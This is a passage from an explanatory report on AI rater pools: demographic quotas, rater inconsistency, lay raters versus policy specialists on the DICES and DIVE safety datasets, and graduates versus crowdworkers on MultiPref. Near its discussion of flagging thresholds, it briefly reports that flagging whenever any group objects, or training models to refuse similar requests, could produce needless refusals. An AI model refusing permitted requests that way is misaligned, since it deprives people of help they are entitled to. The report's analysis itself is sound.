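"The public" here means Prolific volunteers in 22 overlapping groups. The US and the UK each had three age groups (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over) and four ethnic groups. The US also had three political affiliation groups, and the UK had five. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat, for example, belonged to three groups and could take part once for each. Petrova and colleagues collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each group, regardless of its size.

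They then weighted the groups by their real shares of the population. Their statistical model gives each chatbot a baseline skill and adds or subtracts a little for each age band, ethnic group and political affiliation. If d is chatbot A's lead over chatbot B with a particular rater, and t is the general tendency to call a tie, then:

chance that A wins = e^d / (e^d + e^−d + t)

A chatbot's score for the whole population comes from averaging its adjustments by population share:

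population skill = baseline + (1/√3) × (weighted age adjustment + weighted ethnicity adjustment + weighted politics adjustment)

Suppose a chatbot's adjustment is +0.3 among the youngest raters, zero in the middle band and −0.3 among the oldest, and that these bands make up 30%, 30% and 40% of adults. Against a rival of equal baseline skill that all ages like equally, it would win about 59% of the decided comparisons among the young and 41% among the old. It would win 49% across all adults, so a developer who asked only young people would pick the chatbot that adults as a whole like slightly less.

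Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, also ranked first with the older group in both countries. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 within political groups and 1.3 within ethnic groups.

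Those shifts look larger than they are, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so a small change in skill can move a model several places. But chance error probably doesn't explain why age came first. Petrova and colleagues split age into fewer groups than ethnicity, which should have made the age rankings steadier.

The raters also chose their own topics, which is a more serious problem. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about sport, the age gap could partly reflect how well each model handles those subjects. The study didn't test gender or education. It also provides little evidence about safety, because raters called a tie in 65% of comparisons on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", compared with 10% when choosing the overall winner.

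Petrova and colleagues also checked whether traits have effects in combination that they don't have separately. When British raters were grouped by both politics and ethnicity, the combination of the two traits accounted for about half of the variation in tie rates between groups. That would be a problem for quotas that treat each trait separately, but much of it may be noise because some groups were tiny. Only 26 observations, for example, came from Black supporters of Reform UK.

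### Models trained on one group's labels

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Ali, Zhao and colleagues also trained models on different groups' feedback. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, again through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. The answers came from a model without safety training, so that raters would see some bad ones.

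Different traits mattered for different qualities. Men found the answers less toxic and less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than liberals and white participants did. Age mattered only for helpfulness, which raters aged 51 to 60 scored lower. Of the five qualities, helpfulness is probably the closest to the overall preference HUMAINE measures, so the two studies' findings on age are fairly consistent.

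Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers. The table compares the gaps between these models with the effects of some technical choices. A difference of 0.05 is about five percentage points.

| What Ali and colleagues varied | Quality scored | Difference in score |
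|---|---|---|
| Raters' politics: liberal or conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Raters' ethnicity: white or Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Raters' gender: women or men | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Rating scale: five points or two | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Disagreement: keep every rating or take the majority's | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Training method: DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Models trained on feedback from liberals, white participants and women came out as more emotionally aware or less toxic.

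The gender gap is the only demographic difference reported on the same measure as the technical choices. It is slightly smaller than the effect of the rating scale and a quarter of the effect of the training method. Because it compares an all-female pool with an all-male one, even this gap overstates the likely effect of changing who the raters are. A quota might lower the share of women from 60% to 50%. If the effect is proportional, that would change toxicity by about 0.0035, whereas changing the rating scale changes it by the full 0.044.

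Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, even though that leaves only one rating per answer, so having more data doesn't fully explain the gain from keeping them all. Training only on answers where all the raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039. Raters disagreed roughly 85% of the time, so this rule discarded most of the data.

Seven model architectures gave consistent results, but all learned from the same ratings, so their agreement doesn't show that another few hundred men and women would produce the same gap. Training models on random halves of the raters would have shown how large a gap arises by chance.

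The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have been biased. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with human raters on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. When the models were not instructed to take a group's perspective, their ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. The study did not include GPT-4o-mini, but if it has the same bias, it would tend to favor a model trained on white participants' feedback. That model might then seem more emotionally aware partly because its responses fit the judge's standard of emotional awareness.

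Raters in the same demographic group also agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups, and 0.38 among both women and men.

### Predicting a single rater's label

If demographics explained much of the disagreement, knowing a rater's age, gender, race and education should help predict that rater's labels. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on 147,297 labels from 2,614 American raters, who judged whether texts were intimate, offensive, polite, unsafe or positive in tone. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict the label that a particular rater gave to a particular text. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics, the rater's ID number, or both.

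Demographics helped a little when the model was tested on new texts labeled by raters it had already seen. Each rater's identification number helped much more, and adding demographics to it brought no further gain. For raters the model had never seen, demographics added almost nothing.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics had seemed to help with familiar raters because the model mostly used the profiles to identify individuals. The intimacy data, for instance, included only one Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 without a college degree, but 16 white women aged 18 to 24 with a degree. The gains came mostly from raters with unique profiles. Raters with common profiles should have been the easiest to learn about if demographics mattered, but predictions for them did not consistently improve.

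The test left out politics. Its sentiment data came only from people over 50, which limited its ability to detect an effect of age there. The test also scored the model on whether it chose the right point on the scale, so it could miss modest group differences, which seldom change the best guess about one person.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used a more sensitive measure, the probability that a model gave to each rater's actual label, which picks up even small improvements. Demographics still did little to improve predictions of labels for hate speech or chatbot safety. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation predicted answers well.

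An alternative to demographics is the value profile, a short description of what a rater seems to care about. One language model writes the profile from some of the rater's past labels, using phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model uses the profile to predict the rater's other labels. In the four largest datasets studied, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the labels they came from.

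Sorensen and colleagues then used a program to choose two, four or eight profiles from a hundred candidates to represent all the raters. It chose the set that gave the most accurate predictions when each rater was assigned the best-fitting profile. Raters with the same profile formed a cluster. Two clusters predicted chatbot safety ratings better than the raters' country did. Four clusters predicted hate speech ratings better than religiosity did, and opinion survey answers better than political ideology did. These were the most predictive single traits, and each divided the raters into at least as many groups as the clusters did.

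The two safety clusters differed mainly in how easily people took offense. With four clusters, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups. In the opinion survey, by contrast, the clusters largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives, although the program had no data on the raters' politics.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to demographics, because the program placed each rater in a cluster using that rater's earlier labels on the same task, and past labels ought to predict future ones. Also, a language model inferred these values, rather than the raters stating them, and several sets of values could explain the same labels.

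Balancing a panel by values therefore takes more work than balancing it by age. A developer could ask volunteers to rate a few sample answers before selection to see who takes offense easily. But no census records what share of the public takes offense easily, so the developer would also have to ask a random sample of the population to rate the same answers to know the right balance.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

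Some of the apparent disagreement between raters comes from individual raters scoring inconsistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in PRISM, the dataset behind the sortition panel, where a rater had scored nearly identical material twice. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

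Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two cases. People have no real opinion about a greeting, but they give it a number because the form requires one. An answer about Kanye West does engage their opinions, but it can seem balanced or evasive, and the score depends on which the rater notices that day.

A rater's score can also depend on how a prompt is worded. The *PluriHarms* dataset (2026) contains American raters' scores of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. The same rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person scored a request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs is a small sample for estimating a general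 rate.

Their most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The method behind it needs some care. No rater in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured something else. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated:

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same rater's scores for randomly chosen prompts

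A value near 1 means the theme did not affect how widely the scores varied. The researchers divided the raters at the median and repeatedly drew groups of five from each half and from the full pool. They called a prompt harmful if most of a group scored it above 50.

According to their appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the five raters came from the consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. The headline figure of 18.6% seems to add these together, since 28 is 18.6% of about 150. If so, removing the inconsistent raters alone changed about 11% of the verdicts.

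The changes happened because the two halves disagreed about harm, with consistent raters scoring prompts 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes labels toward permissiveness. But prompts on the same theme can differ a great deal in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 10 to a worried question about self-injury and 90 to a request for methods is distinguishing between them well, yet would get a high inconsistency score, while a rater who gives both 90 would look consistent. Dropping the "inconsistent" half may therefore remove careful or lenient people and leave strict ones, which changes whose values the labels reflect.

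The study's own statistics add to this doubt. Inconsistency varied over four times as much between themes as between raters, possibly because some themes contain a wider range of prompts. Age, gender, race, education, income and politics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so demographic quotas will not change how many inconsistent raters a study recruits.

Repeating items is a better test, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that it would be cheap. They suggest showing each rater 5–8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. For a project of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. Repeating items still wouldn't reveal raters who understand the question differently, such as someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting".

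### How a weak trait shifts an average

Group differences can be real and yet nearly useless for predicting one person's label. Suppose women score a prompt's harmfulness at 52.5 on average and men at 47.5. Within each gender, people's usual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each person's score varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 15. Variances add, so the total standard deviation within each gender is the square root of 400 + 225, or 25 points.

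Gender explains only about 1% of the variance in scores. Knowing a rater's gender reduces the typical error of a predicted score from 25.1 points to 25. A randomly chosen woman gives a higher score than a randomly chosen man 56% of the time.

In an average over many raters, individual differences and inconsistency mostly cancel out. The gap between groups does not, if the pool has the wrong mix:

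shift in the average = (group's share of the pool − its share of the population) × gap between the groups

If women make up 70% of the pool but half of the population, the five-point gap between women and men raises the average by 0.2 × 5, or one point. With 100 raters, that hardly matters, because the margin of error is about five points either way. With 2,400 raters, the margin is one point. In a larger pool, the imbalance becomes the bigger problem, and recruiting more people in the same way will not remove it.

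A one-point error changes which answer wins only for prompts where preferences are almost evenly split. But preference training can magnify the error, because it exaggerates majorities. If 55% of women and 45% of men prefer answer A to answer B, the population is evenly split, but a pool that is 70% women prefers A by 52% to 48%. Under the ideal formula for preference training, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that writes both answers equally often, the trained model would write A 69% of the time.

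Quotas can remove this kind of bias, but they add almost no precision. When a trait explains 1% of the variance, the average from 100 raters chosen at random within exact quotas is about as precise as the average from 101 raters chosen at random without quotas.

The formula also suggests setting quotas first on traits where the pool is badly out of balance and the groups' labels differ widely. For general chatbot preferences, age probably meets both conditions. Only 7% of PRISM's raters were 65 or older, and age divided HUMAINE's raters more than politics or ethnicity did. For political questions, party affiliation is the obvious choice. Adding many quotas on traits with little connection to the task will mostly make the panel harder to fill.

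A panel that matches the census may still not match the population's values. If people who take offense easily avoid signing up to read toxic text, the raters from every age band and ethnic group will be more tolerant of it than the group as a whole, and no demographic quota or weight will correct for that.

There are other reasons to recruit from every group. To discover that a small group sees an answer differently, a developer has to ask enough of its members, as Petrova and colleagues did by collecting similar numbers of comparisons from each group. If a panel is supposed to have authority over a model, in Coyne's sense, people may also have a claim to be represented even if their labels match everyone else's.

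## Safety labels from the public and from policy specialists

Companies that run chatbots and image generators employ trust and safety specialists to write rules about what their products may produce and train others to apply them. Researchers at Google have twice compared safety labels from such specialists with labels from a varied pool of laypeople on the same AI outputs. The specialists were much stricter than the laypeople on hostile chatbot conversations but more lenient on generated images, especially about stereotypes.

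The two results contradict each other less than they appear to, because the researchers chose items and counted votes differently and used different kinds of specialist. The finding least affected by these differences is that policy-trained raters approve many stereotyped images that laypeople consider harmful.

### Hostile conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES-350, a collection of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier dataset had both expert labels on every item and so many lay raters.

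"The public" here means paid raters in the United States. Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers from 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four ethnic groups. They recruited 123 people and later dropped 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Ages were less evenly spread, with 49 raters from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.

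Every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their verdict was "unsafe".

The "experts" were in-house staff who define the guidelines for raters and oversee safety testing. One expert labeled each conversation, and a pool of five checked the label.

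The expert label and the lay majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations, or about 119. Only the experts said "unsafe" in 30% of all conversations, and only the lay majority did in 4%, so the experts' rate of "unsafe" labels was 26 percentage points higher.

The majority vote accounts for some of that gap. Individual lay raters were not especially lenient, since 33% of their 36,400 verdicts were "unsafe". But if 45 of the 104 raters objected to a reply and the rest accepted it, the majority label would be "safe", the same as if nobody had objected.

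The 34% figure is also weak evidence about ordinary chatbot use, because Aroyo and colleagues started from deliberately hostile conversations and drew about half of the sample from those already labeled "unsafe".

### Generated images

The image dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the picture an image generator produced from it. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, took the pairs from a public contest whose entrants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that led to harmful pictures. The researchers sorted 450 pairs under bias, 300 under sexually explicit imagery and 250 under violence.

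The public pool had 637 raters in 30 groups of nearly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. All came from Prolific, lived in the United States or Britain, had at least a technical or community college education, and had agreed in advance to see harmful content. Each rater rated about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 ratings.

The raters scored each picture from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for harm to themselves and once for harm to other people. Their agreement was low, with an overall reliability of 0.24 on a chance-corrected score like kappa.

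Group differences explain only a little of this. When a woman and a man from comparable groups rated the same kind of picture for harm to themselves, the woman had a 55% chance of giving the higher score. The figure was 57% for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and 50.3% for Generation Z compared with people aged 44 or over, close to the 50% expected if there were no difference. When raters judged harm to others, the figures fell to 52% for gender and 53% for Black and White raters, so people of different backgrounds seem to agree more about what will upset others than about what upsets them.

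Some combinations of traits stood out more than single traits did. Black raters from Generation Z, for example, had a reliability of 0.33 among themselves but 0.24 with everyone else.

The specialists in DIVE were "policy raters", professionals trained in safety guidelines. Five of them had rated each pair as safe, unsafe or unsure during the original contest, and a majority rated 24% of the 1,000 pairs unsafe. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) had analysed the same project earlier in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*. They found that 25% of the images were rated safe by a majority of the specialists but unsafe by the diverse pool. They noted that the experts in DICES had instead tended to be stricter than the diverse raters.

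Most of the problems involved bias. The bias prompts included "beautiful secretary" and "a group of typical scientists", and the pictures often showed a stereotype but no insult or injury. One lay rater objected that "A secretary does not have to be a woman". The policy raters and two automated safety classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias prompt-image pairs (68%), compared with 38% of the explicit pairs and 35% of the violent ones.

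However, according to the 2024 analysis, the diverse raters saw no harm in many pictures that the specialists had marked as violent. A company that replaced its policy specialists with these lay raters would probably catch more stereotypes and let through more violent pictures.

### Choosing pictures that specialists had passed

Rastogi and colleagues wanted pictures that people would disagree about, so they chose them partly by how the policy raters had voted. They gave priority to even splits. When those ran out, they preferred pairs that all five raters had called safe to pairs that all five had called unsafe. Each pair's contest entrant had called it unsafe by submitting it, so five "safe" votes still counted as a disagreement.

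The effect on the mix was large:

| Policy raters who said "unsafe" | Pairs in the contest | Share | Pairs in DIVE | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,768 | 34% | 366 | 37% |
| One | 447 | 9% | 228 | 23% |
| Two | 219 | 4% | 165 | 17% |
| Three | 196 | 4% | 134 | 13% |
| Four | 281 | 5% | 52 | 5% |
| All five | 2,308 | 44% | 55 | 6% |

Across the whole contest, a majority of the policy raters flagged 2,785 of 5,219 pairs, or 53%. They flagged only 24% in DIVE because the selection removed nearly all the pairs they were sure were unsafe, so the 24% does not measure how strict policy raters generally are.

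The selection also makes any second pool look stricter than the first. Five people's votes depend partly on chance, and some of the 366 pairs with no "unsafe" votes would have received one or two from a different five. If Rastogi and colleagues had asked new policy raters to judge the 1,000 pairs, those raters might well have flagged more than 24%. The difference would have shown how much of the gap with the lay pool came from the selection.

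This explains the pattern across types of harm less well. The same order of preference applied to bias, explicit imagery and violence, yet the specialists passed far more of the bias pairs. They passed many of these unanimously, which suggests that stereotypes seldom counted as violations under the guidelines, or under the raters' reading of them.

The way Rastogi and colleagues combined the lay scores had effects in both directions. They first took the higher of each rater's two scores, one for harm to themselves and one for harm to others. A person who found a picture harmless but guessed that it would hurt someone else therefore counted as reporting harm, which made the pool look stricter than personal reactions alone would have. The average score for harm to others was higher than the average for harm to oneself in every ethnic group. Among White raters, the averages were 1.15 and 0.77.

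They then used the most common score as the pool's rating, which can hide many raters' concerns. Suppose that 12 of 30 raters score a picture 0, five score it 1, six score it 2, four score it 3 and three score it 4. The most common score is 0, so the picture counts as completely safe, although 18 of the 30 raters reported some harm.

### Moving the threshold

A developer can flag an output even when fewer than half of the raters object. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a study of DICES-350, includes a conversation that shows how much the choice of threshold matters. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure.

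Overall, 59% of the raters called the reply "unsafe", enough to flag it at a threshold of either 50% or 30%. The share was 36% among White raters (9 of 25), compared with 70% among Black raters (16 of 23). If a developer had asked only the 25 White raters, the reply would have been flagged at the 30% threshold but not at 50%.

A pool that resembled the country might have passed it too. The remaining 56 raters, who were Asian, Latino or multiracial, objected 64% of the time. If White people make up about 60% of US adults and Black people about 12%, the weighted share is:

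0.60 × 36% + 0.12 × 70% + 0.28 × 64% = 48%

Reweighting the same votes to look more like the population therefore turns "unsafe" into "safe" under majority rule, while a 30% threshold gives "unsafe" either way. The 48% is not a good estimate of American opinion, because the 36% for White raters comes from only 25 people and could easily be off by 19 points. But it shows that the DICES pool, in which White people are about a quarter of the raters, can't represent the public without adjustment. Equal group sizes also raise the scores in DIVE slightly. The average score for harm to oneself was about 0.96 with five equal ethnic groups, and would have been about 0.87 if 60% of the raters had been White.

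Most safety projects can't afford 104 raters per item. Aroyo and colleagues put the usual number at three to five. With five raters, it takes two objections to flag an output at a 30% threshold and three under majority rule. The table gives the chance of a flag when the five raters are drawn at random from a large population.

| Share of the population that objects | Flagged by three or more of five | Flagged by two or more of five |
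|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 36% | 25% | 59% |
| 60% | 68% | 91% |

The lower threshold more than doubles the chance of catching an output that 36% of people find unsafe, but it also flags about a quarter of the outputs that 80% of people accept. Whether it is worth using depends on what the product does and what happens to flagged outputs. Having a specialist review a flagged conversation has little downside, but training a model to refuse every similar request could make it much less useful.

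### Small groups and vetoes

With a 30% threshold, small groups still depend on other people's votes. If every Black person in a representative US panel objected to a reply and nobody else did, only about 12% of the panel would object.

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated teams of social media moderators. They used judgments by 16,221 Americans on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, who had said which of 102,463 comments a platform should remove. For each team, Chen and Lee calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by a given group would be eliminated by removing the comments the team rejected.

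In the main simulation, one randomly chosen moderator from the team decided each case. Even when the team matched the US population, Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users got less protection than other groups. LGB users got as much protection as everyone else only when LGB moderators made up about 40% of the team. When five moderators decided each case by majority vote, that share rose to about 70%, and Black users got as much protection as White users only when about 60% of the team was Black.

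The higher figure for majority voting makes sense, because a group that makes up 10% of the pool usually loses the vote when it disagrees with the rest, but would decide about 10% of the cases if one random person decided each. The pattern persisted even when one objection out of five was enough for removal. Chen and Lee had to estimate many of the votes for these rules because few people had judged any one comment, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

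The alternative is to count each group separately and flag an output if most people in any one group object. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, estimated how many extra flags this would produce. They sorted raters by country into up to four cultural groups, using a map of national values drawn from the World Values Survey. They used whichever country each dataset recorded, such as the rater's country of birth, residence or nationality. Then they looked for items that a majority in exactly one group would probably consider unsafe.

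They found 123 such items (13.9%) among the 887 in DIVE with enough ratings. In DICES-990, a companion to DICES-350 with raters in India and the United States, they found 130 (13.1%) among 990. Most were items that only raters from countries with more traditional values and more concern for economic and physical security judged unsafe.

These estimates depend heavily on the probability threshold. Saakyan and colleagues counted an item if it was more likely than not to divide the groups in this way. When they required a probability of 70%, the share of such items across all their datasets fell from roughly 10% to about 3%. In DIVE, they also treated any score above zero as "unsafe". Their analysis is still useful for deciding which items are worth paying more groups to rate.

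Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with any group that says "unsafe" could lead to censorship and needless refusals. The risk grows with the number of groups. If each group wrongly flagged a random 5% of harmless outputs, independently of the other groups, 19% of harmless outputs would get at least one flag with four groups, and 79% would with the 30 groups in DIVE.

### Harm or compliance with a policy

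The specialists and the public answered somewhat different questions. According to *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), the expert raters in DIVE followed prescribed guidelines and chose "safe" or "unsafe", while the crowd scored harm as they perceived it. A picture of a woman as a secretary, for example, might break no rule but still seem harmful to many people.

In DICES, the expert labels came from members of the team that defines the guidelines. If a label is meant to record what the company's policy requires, the experts were right almost by definition, and the lay majority was wrong in all 119 disagreements. In Coyne's terms, lay raters would then be extending the designers' judgment and doing it badly. If a label is meant to record what the public finds unsafe, the 119 cases show where the policy differs from public opinion. Neither study tracked whether anyone came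 to harm, so neither can show which group predicts harm better.

The DICES questions blurred the distinction between rule-breaking and injury to people for the lay raters too. They could mark a reply "unsafe" for endorsing a celebrity, which mainly breaks a company rule, or for encouraging violence. Raters who had never worked with the rule might not think to report an endorsement. Sorting the experts' stated reasons into rule-breaking and injury to people would show how much of the 30% comes from such cases.

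Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed DICES-350 in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* to find out what individual raters had reacted to. An AI model tagged each conversation with plain descriptions, such as whether the chatbot had asked a follow-up question. A program then searched for short rules that reproduced each rater's verdicts, and the researchers compared these with rules that reproduced the expert labels.

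Some lay raters apparently misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe when the user said something hateful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging the user, or when it asked a friendly question that invited more hateful remarks. The experts had called such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the objections were reasonable and the policy was unclear.

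A majority vote treats all three causes alike, but each needs a different remedy. Better instructions should fix the misunderstanding. The company has to decide whether changing the subject is good enough, and adding more raters won't settle that. It must also choose whose view to follow where groups sincerely disagree about what is harmful.

The reanalysis explains only part of the DICES result. Its examples are all replies that the experts accepted and some lay raters rejected, but the much larger disagreement was over replies that only the experts considered unsafe. The study also describes the data as coming from all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped, so some of the apparent misunderstandings may be the result of careless rating.

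Rastogi and colleagues (2024) suggested that the stereotypes policy raters missed in DIVE pointed to "potential gaps in policy". They could not rule out another explanation, because nobody had recorded the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity. If most of these raters came from groups that the stereotypes did not target, their backgrounds might have contributed to the misses as much as their training.

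The lay ratings hint that demographic background was not the main cause of the disagreement between specialists and lay raters. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one demographic group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that one group of five usually flagged and the other usually passed. White raters missed 17 of the 450 bias pairs that the other raters flagged. Black, Latino and South Asian raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that everyone else missed. These differences are real but small compared with the quarter of all images on which the specialists and the lay pool disagreed, though the comparison is rough because the two counts used different scoring rules.

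A direct test would be to give the safety guidelines to a random half of a pool of lay raters and ask the other half for their own views of harm. If the half with the guidelines passed the stereotyped pictures, the guidelines would be the cause of the gap. If both halves flagged them, the cause would more likely be who the policy raters were or how their employer had trained them.

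## Technical answers judged by crowdworkers and by graduates in the subject

When crowdworkers and graduates in the subject judged the same chatbot answers for a dataset called MultiPref, the graduates disagreed with one another half the time, and their verdicts differed from the crowdworkers' not much more than chance would predict. Most of the disagreement was about length and style, whereas a degree should help most when an answer is simply right or wrong. Expertise matters far more on hard questions that an outsider can't look up. If the raters can't check such answers, training on their labels can also make a model's mistakes harder to spot.

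### Two crowdworkers and two graduates

The Allen Institute for AI released the MultiPref dataset in 2024. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), it contains 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts, with labels from 227 raters. Two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field compared each pair. Each rater either called a tie or chose the better answer and said whether it was significantly or only slightly better.

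*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the raters came from Prolific. The dataset's creators defined experts by education, so the "experts" were crowdworkers with advanced degrees, a less demanding standard than practicing a profession. The "crowd" was a convenience sample of fluent English speakers.

The graduates could make little use of their degrees on many of the prompts, such as a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky".

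### Disagreement within and between the pools

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers' labels with those of graduates in the subject, after reducing each label to A, B or a tie. The two graduates who judged a pair of answers gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Jha doesn't report this rate for the crowdworkers, but the study's other numbers imply that the crowdworkers agreed with each other on only 55% of the pairs where the graduates agreed.

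With two raters in each pool, there is no majority when they disagree, so the results depend on how the analyst breaks ties. Under the rules Jha tried, the pools chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs. Jha therefore relied mainly on the 2,885 pairs where the two raters within each pool agreed. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

These figures need a baseline, because two pairs of raters from the same pool would also differ sometimes. Suppose that every rater, with or without a degree, has a two-thirds chance of preferring one answer, a one-sixth chance of preferring the other, and a one-sixth chance of calling a tie. Two raters would then agree half of the time:

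(2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 1/2

If we compared two such pairs of raters, keeping only the cases where both raters in each pair agreed, the pairs would give different labels 20% of the time and choose opposite winners 10% of the time. These rates are close to what Jha found, even though the raters in this example have identical tastes and knowledge.

Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which would probably lower the disagreement expected from chance, so part of the gap may be real. To estimate how much, an analyst could take MultiPref's data, randomly split each pair's four labels into two groups of two, recompute the figures, and check how much larger the gap is between graduates and crowdworkers than between the random groups. Jha does not report such a test.

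Jha also examined labels from MT-Bench, an older chatbot benchmark, where one pool of raters was the benchmark's authors and the other was experts they had recruited. On the 246 comparisons where each pool was unanimous, the two pools gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. These two groups of experts differed about as much as graduates and crowdworkers did.

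Other results suggest that MultiPref's pools do differ slightly. Switching from graduates' to crowdworkers' labels changed the win rates of the dataset's six chatbots by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. By a rough calculation, chance would usually change them by about one point. Jha also had three AI models judge a sample of the pairs, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the graduates. If the two pools' labels were interchangeable, the AI judges should have agreed equally with both.

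The reason for this lean is unclear. Jha suggests that developers may have trained the AI judges on crowdworkers' preferences, but he could not check this. The graduates' labels may also have been noisier. The lean is small compared with the judges' inconsistency, since swapping the order of the two answers reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

A developer who only wants to rank a few chatbots can mostly ignore these differences. Both pools put the six chatbots in the same order, because individual disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. The pools are less likely to agree on the order when there are more chatbots to rank. Jha estimates that changing pools would move at least one chatbot 28% of the time in a ranking of six and 86% of the time in a ranking of ten.

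Reward models learn from individual pairs, so they might be more sensitive to the choice of rater pool. Jha conjectures that they are, but did not train any reward models.

### Weighting raters by their record

If people within each pool differ nearly as much as the pools do, a developer may do better to assess raters one by one than to sort them by degree. RE-PO, a training method that Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RE-PO*, does this while it trains the language model. It starts by assuming that every rater is fairly reliable. For each label, it then combines the rater's estimated reliability, r, with the probability, p, that the model being trained currently gives to the rater's choice:

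confidence in the label = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

Suppose the model gives a rater's choice a 20% chance of being right. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, confidence in the label is 69%, so training still favors the rater's choice. If the reliability is 0.6, confidence drops to 27%, and training favors the other answer. The method then sets each rater's reliability to the average confidence in that rater's labels, and repeats both steps as training continues.

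On MultiPref, the method found most raters reliable and discounted the labels of a sizable minority. Cao and colleagues compared the resulting models with ones they had trained by ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model.

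The method assumes that each pair has one true preference and treats any other label as an error. That makes sense for a chemistry problem. On a question of taste, however, a careful rater who likes short answers would look unreliable if most of the others liked long ones. The AI judge may share the majority's taste, in which case the higher win rates partly reflect that shared taste.

### Length, format and error

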